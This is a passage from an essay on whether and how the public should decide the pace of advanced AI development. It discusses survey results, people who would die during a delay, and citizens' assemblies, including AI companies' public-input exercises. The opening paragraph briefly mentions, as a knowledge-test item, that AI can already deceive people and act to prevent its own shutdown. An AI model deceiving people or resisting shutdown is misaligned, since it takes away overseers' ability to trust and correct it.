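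Better-informed people may also be more cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77% thought the chance of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. But the test itself partly accounts for this result, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge were more open to unrestricted development, and 52% of those who worked in AI supported it. People who work in AI may understand the technology better than the rest of the public, but they also earn their living from it.

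The public is better placed to judge ends than methods. Voters don't need to know how to test a model for hidden flaws to say whether they would accept a 1% risk for a chance at much longer lives, and expertise in machine learning doesn't settle that question. Overruling their answer for their own good is a kind of paternalism. Häggström makes the same charge against anyone who holds that people are simply confused about what they want.

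### People who would die waiting

People who would die during a delay are the hardest case for the objection that the AI race imposes risk on people who had no say in it. Their loss would be irreversible, and many of them would have no more say in the delay than others have in the race. Consulting only people who are afraid of AI would be unfair to them.

Old and seriously ill adults do have a voice, since they can vote, and in many countries old people vote more than young ones do. Those without a voice are mainly people in poor countries, who couldn't take part if the United States decided alone. Including them might speed up a launch, since many will die young without better medicine, or slow it down, since they may expect to wait decades for any new treatment to reach them. Nobody knows which they would prefer, so there is good reason to ask them.

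People who would die during a delay have a claim to be heard and to have their deaths weighed in the decision. They don't have a veto over everyone else, and neither does a healthy person who fears the risk. If people decided to wait through a fair procedure, those who would die would have a strong complaint about the decision but a weaker one about how it was made.

### Trials of public deliberation

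A citizens' assembly addresses some weaknesses of polls. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, give them time and expert advice, and ask them to agree on recommendations. In early 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss how the European Union should handle AI and make non-binding recommendations.

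AI companies have also consulted the public, although Truthdig says they never asked for people's opinions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own rules and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one rule from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to those it used to train Claude. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of gathering public input. In 2025 it changed parts of its guidelines for model behaviour after surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide.

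These exercises changed how AI models talk to people. None covered whether companies should build superintelligence or how fast they should go, and in each case the company kept the right to ignore the participants' answers.

An assembly can have much more influence if a government commits to acting on its recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens began to consider the country's abortion ban in November 2016 and recommended ending it. The government held a referendum in May 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. Assemblies can also be international, at least on a small scale. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, though it had no formal power.

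The Irish process took 18 months. If AI were progressing at ten times its former pace, 18 months would bring 15 years' worth of progress, and the members would be discussing systems that were long out of date. An assembly on AI would therefore have to meet before the fast period began and set conditions, such as the highest risk the public would accept and who must confirm that a new system stays below it.
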